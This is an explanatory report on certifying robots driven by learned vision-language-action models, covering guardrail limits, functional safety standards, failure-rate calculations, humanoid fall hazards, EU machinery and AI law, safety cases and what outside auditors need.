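The argument that a robot needs an enforced limit outside the large network is convincing, but it doesn't follow that several guardrails together are sufficient. The decision gate has to recognise knives, phones and intentions, so it will probably be another large model with the same weaknesses as the first. It may also be slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes designs in which a fast geometric filter runs alongside semantic checks that happen about once per second. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre between semantic checks, so they can stop a bad plan but are too infrequent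 to stop a bad movement.

Guardrails also reduce performance, and adding more reduces it further. Five modules that each wrongly interrupt 1% of clearings, independently of one another, together interrupt nearly 5%. Agarwal's shield reduced task success by 1 to 7 percentage points in four kinds of obstacle motion, although more runs succeeded without a collision. A correction can also move the robot into a position from which the network outputs the same command again. This could be why replacing so few actions prevented so many successes in the SmolVLA version of FEARL.

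Each guardrail also needs a safe action to take when it rejects a command. In Agarwal's shield, if no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot executes the network's original command, so it is unprotected in the most difficult situations. FEARL's indoor robot can have a similar problem. If obstacles are within 0.2 metres on both sides, its rules forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward, and it has no action for standing still.

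Stopping isn't always safe. A humanoid that freezes in mid-stride may fall on someone. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against the table keeps the hand trapped, and if it stops while pouring hot water, the water keeps flowing. The engineer has to design a safe response for each case, and the action gate has to detect which case applies.

A small component can prevent only the harms it can detect. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup placed too close to the edge of a table. Lidar distances and the robot's position can't reveal this hazard. An engineer could add a camera and a classifier for fragile objects, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier, however small the Safety module is.

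## Presenting the evidence to a safety assessor

A safety assessor checks a manufacturer's evidence against published standards and decides whether it shows that a machine is safe enough. The assessor often works for a testing company such as SGS or TÜV SÜD. Most of these standards belong to functional safety, a discipline engineers developed for equipment whose behaviour they had specified in advance.

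### Hazards and safety functions

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone and estimates how severe and how likely each is. They try to remove each hazard by changing the design. If they can't, they add protective devices, and rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. For the arm, this could mean weaker motors, then a device that limits its speed, then a warning in the manual to keep hands away from the cups.

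A safety function brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, a speed limiter could cut the motors' power if the gripper exceeds 25 centimetres per second. The standard ISO 13849 grades such functions by how often they fail dangerously, from performance level a (the weakest) to e. Level d, a common target for industrial robots, means an average of one dangerous failure every one to ten million hours.

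Testing alone can't show that dangerous failures are this rare. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, showing a rate below one in a million per hour takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years with one arm. Showing a rate below one in ten million takes about 3,400 years.

Engineers instead calculate the rate from the parts. In a simplified example, the limiter has two channels, and either can cut the power. Each fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ of once in 100,000 hours, and a daily self-test ($\tau$ = 24 hours) finds a failed channel. A fraction $\beta$ = 2% of failures, such as those from an overheated cabinet, disable both channels at once. The limiter as a whole then fails at a rate of about

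$$\lambda^2\tau + \beta\lambda = 0.0024\times10^{-6} + 0.2\times10^{-6} \approx 0.2\times10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is one failure in 5 million hours, which meets level d. Nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

If each channel uses a copy of the same network to detect a hand, a glove that causes one copy to miss the hand also causes the other to miss it. For such errors, $\beta$ is close to 1, and no parts catalogue lists $\lambda$. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, run perception and safety checks on two computing modules in parallel, and describe their prototype as a path toward level d. The second module helps if a chip fails, but not if both modules miss the same hand.

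In functional safety, systematic failures are faults that come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers normally prevent them by writing down every requirement and checking the software against each one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, explains why this method doesn't work for machine learning. The training data take the place of a specification, so there are no individual requirements to check. Data that a developer adds to reduce one risk can weaken the measures against another.

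### What the certificates cover

Companies obtain certificates for robots marketed as AI-driven. In February 2026, Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced what the company calls the first such certification of a fast industrial arm that works without a fence. The arm moves at up to 10 metres per second. Range sensors detect moving objects, and the arm adjusts its speed when something approaches. SGS Fimko, a Finnish subsidiary of SGS, issued the certificate, and Mantis states that all 47 safety functions meet level d.

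The company advertises "Physical AI", but its statement lists no learned motion controller among the certified parts. A safety function like this can work the same way whether a person, a program or a VLA model chose the motion. The certificate also does not cover a finished application, because ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). Whoever adds a gripper and a task has to assess the combination.

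The chip company NVIDIA draws a similar boundary inside the computer. Its Halos system for robots includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply and clocks that is physically isolated from the main processor. NVIDIA rates it as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest level in the general functional safety standard IEC 61508. In one configuration, AI programs run in one virtual machine and safety-critical functions in another. NVIDIA says its robotics middleware is "not yet for safety applications".

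But learned components are starting to become part of the safety function. Halos also includes a design in which networks interpret images from cameras around the workplace to help keep people safe, and Agility is building Halos into the human detection system of its humanoid robot Digit. Once a safety function needs a network to recognise people, an assessor can no longer leave learned components out of the certificate.

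### How standards treat a learned controller

TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, classifies AI by its role, using levels A to D, and by how well engineers can check it, using Classes I to III. Level A is AI inside a safety function, and level B is AI that helps engineers develop one. Level C is AI outside the safety function that can still affect it, and level D is AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect. Existing standards are sufficient for checking Class I technology, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. TR 5469 offers no acceptable way to use Class III technology at levels A to C, so it can be used only at level D.

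A VLA model probably belongs in Class III, so the arm's manufacturer would want to argue that the speed limiter puts the model at level D. An assessor could object that if the model keeps pushing the arm to its speed limit, the limiter has to act more often. The report gives a changed demand on the safety system as an example of level C. The model may therefore still need to be assessed, even if the limiter is very good.

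According to the same report, engineers could in theory treat a glass-box controller as Class I if people could completely explain the network's behaviour. But understanding the middle layers is not enough, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. A named feature for "hand near the gripper" would therefore be supporting evidence at most.

TR 5469 is guidance. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The ISO/IEC project record shows that the third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for such systems, reports that it is also the convenor of this work.

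ISO 10218:2025 covers physical matters such as separation and contact force. *ARC* (2026) points out that ISO's robot standards do not address whether a robot can handle an ambiguous instruction or recognise when not to act. An assessor could therefore pass an arm on every clause about motion without checking what it does when told to "clear everything" from a table with a sleeping cat on it.

### Robots that need power to be safe

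Cutting the power is a good safe state for an arm on a table if brakes then hold its joints. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. Mint reports that some humanoids approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and quotes a safety engineer's warning that one that loses power "can fall over and crush you". If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would reach the floor at

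$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.7} \approx 7\ \text{m/s}$$

A real robot's joints would probably fold, which would change how it falls. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases.

A committee is drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea (2026) that work began in May 2025 and publication is expected around May 2028. ISO lists the standard as a committee draft whose scope excludes robots outside industrial workplaces, so it will not cover a humanoid in a kitchen.

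Keeping the learned controller outside the safety function is also harder when the robot has to balance. If a safe stop means crouching slowly, the balance controller has to work during the stop. In Figure's humanoids, that controller is System 0, a neural network. Unless another controller can take over in time, System 0 becomes part of the safety function, at level A.

### What European law requires

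The EU's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety equipment maker Pilz (2023). The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of these concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such a system built in.

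A learned hand detector that stops the arm could fall into these categories. π0.7 apparently would not, because moving cups is not a safety function. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a safety function serves a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk. The law could therefore require outside assessment of the detector but not of π0.7, even though π0.7 might make the arm hit someone's hand. The manufacturer must still meet the regulation's general safety requirements for the whole machine.

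It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving", a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it is, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training. A manufacturer could reply that fixed parameters do not evolve. The consultancy's reading fits the rule's purpose better, but it is not binding.

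The AI Act will apply to these machines indirectly, through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended both laws. The omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where manufacturers in principle need no separate AI assessment, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Commission must instead write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. These rules should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). They cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight and robustness, and monitoring and incident reports after sale.

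The Machinery Regulation might not apply to a kitchen robot, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The manufacturer would have to establish whether a robot arm counts as such an appliance.

### A safety case for the arm

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the manufacturer fits the speed limiter and makes the top claim that, while the arm clears cups at a table with one seated adult, it injures the person's hand less than once in a million hours. The accompanying table divides this claim into four parts.

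| Sub-claim | Evidence | Supported today? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25 cm/s, the arm cannot hit the hand with more than the permitted force | Force calculation, impacts on an instrumented dummy hand | Yes, for the grippers and cups tested |
| The gripper stays below 25 cm/s whatever the network commands | Failure-rate calculation, deliberate faults, proof about the limiter's code | Yes, to level d |
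| The person can free a trapped hand | Tests in every clamping position, with power on and off | Yes, with suitable joints and brakes |
| The network does not scald or cut the hand while moving within these limits | Trials, probes, patching, monitors | No |

The top claim allows one injury per million hours. If every dangerous failure counts as an injury, the limiter uses up 0.2 of that, leaving at most 0.8 for everything else. If the arm then completes 300 one-minute clearings without scalding or cutting the dummy hand, those five hours give an upper bound of 3/5, or 0.6 injuries per hour, which is 750,000 times the remaining allowance.

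The other kinds of evidence don't close this gap. Probes and patching cover only the scenes tested, and bound propagation can't handle a network of this size. A shield would need a detector for hot tea, and the auditor would then have to establish the detector's failure rate.

The manufacturer could narrow the stated use to empty plastic cups. This would replace the unsupported sub-claim with an assumption that nobody leaves tea or a knife within the robot's reach. A supervisor can enforce that in a factory cell, but in a kitchen it depends on a warning in the manual, which is the last resort in functional safety.

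### What an outside auditor needs to see

A video and a success rate are not enough to support the part of the manufacturer's safety case that covers the network. An outside auditor needs at least the following.

- **The weights and the running code.** Patching and bound propagation require the weights. The code determines the number of refinement steps, the delay and how much of each chunk the robot executes. A cryptographic fingerprint lets the auditor confirm that the robots on sale run the version tested.
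- **Activations from real runs**, saved separately for each image patch, together with the images, commands and noise.
- **The training data.** The auditor can check whether they include gloves, hot drinks and people reaching across the table, and keep the test scenes separate from them.
- **Operating logs.** These should record near misses, every action of the limiter and the software version. A rise in the limiter's interventions may reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

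A developer may refuse to hand over weights that cost millions to train. In that case, the auditor could run the tests on the developer's computers, provided the auditor chooses the inputs and can verify the weights' fingerprint.

European law does little to secure this access. The Omnibus strengthened Article 25 of the AI Act, which in some cases requires the original supplier of an AI system to give technical access for testing to a company that turns it into a high-risk system. That right belongs to the company, not to an outside auditor. Article 25 is also not among the articles that apply directly to machinery or the duties that the Commission must carry over. A robot maker that buys a VLA model should therefore write the auditor's access into the contract.

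### After each update

Fixing one fault can cause another, so the auditor can't just repeat the test that failed. After the fix, a feature may represent something different even if it keeps its place in the dictionary. How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on what changed.

| Change | What the auditor must redo | What can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Trials, probes, dictionaries, patching, bounds on the network | Contact forces, the limiter's failure rate |
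| New computer or chunk timing | Delay measurements, closed-loop trials | Contact forces; the limiter's failure rate if its hardware is separate |
| New gripper | Contact forces, clamping tests, trials | Failure rate of the limiter's electronics |
| Retrained hand detector in a safety function | Validation of that safety function, trials | Contact forces |

After retraining, the auditor can do a quick check by running the old and new networks on the same recorded images with the same noise. Large differences show where to test first, but the trials are still necessary when the differences are small, because small differences can grow over a run.

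The Machinery Regulation sets a much higher threshold for a "substantial modification". The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. A monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start would not qualify, even if it changed every parameter in the network and invalidated all of the auditor's trials.
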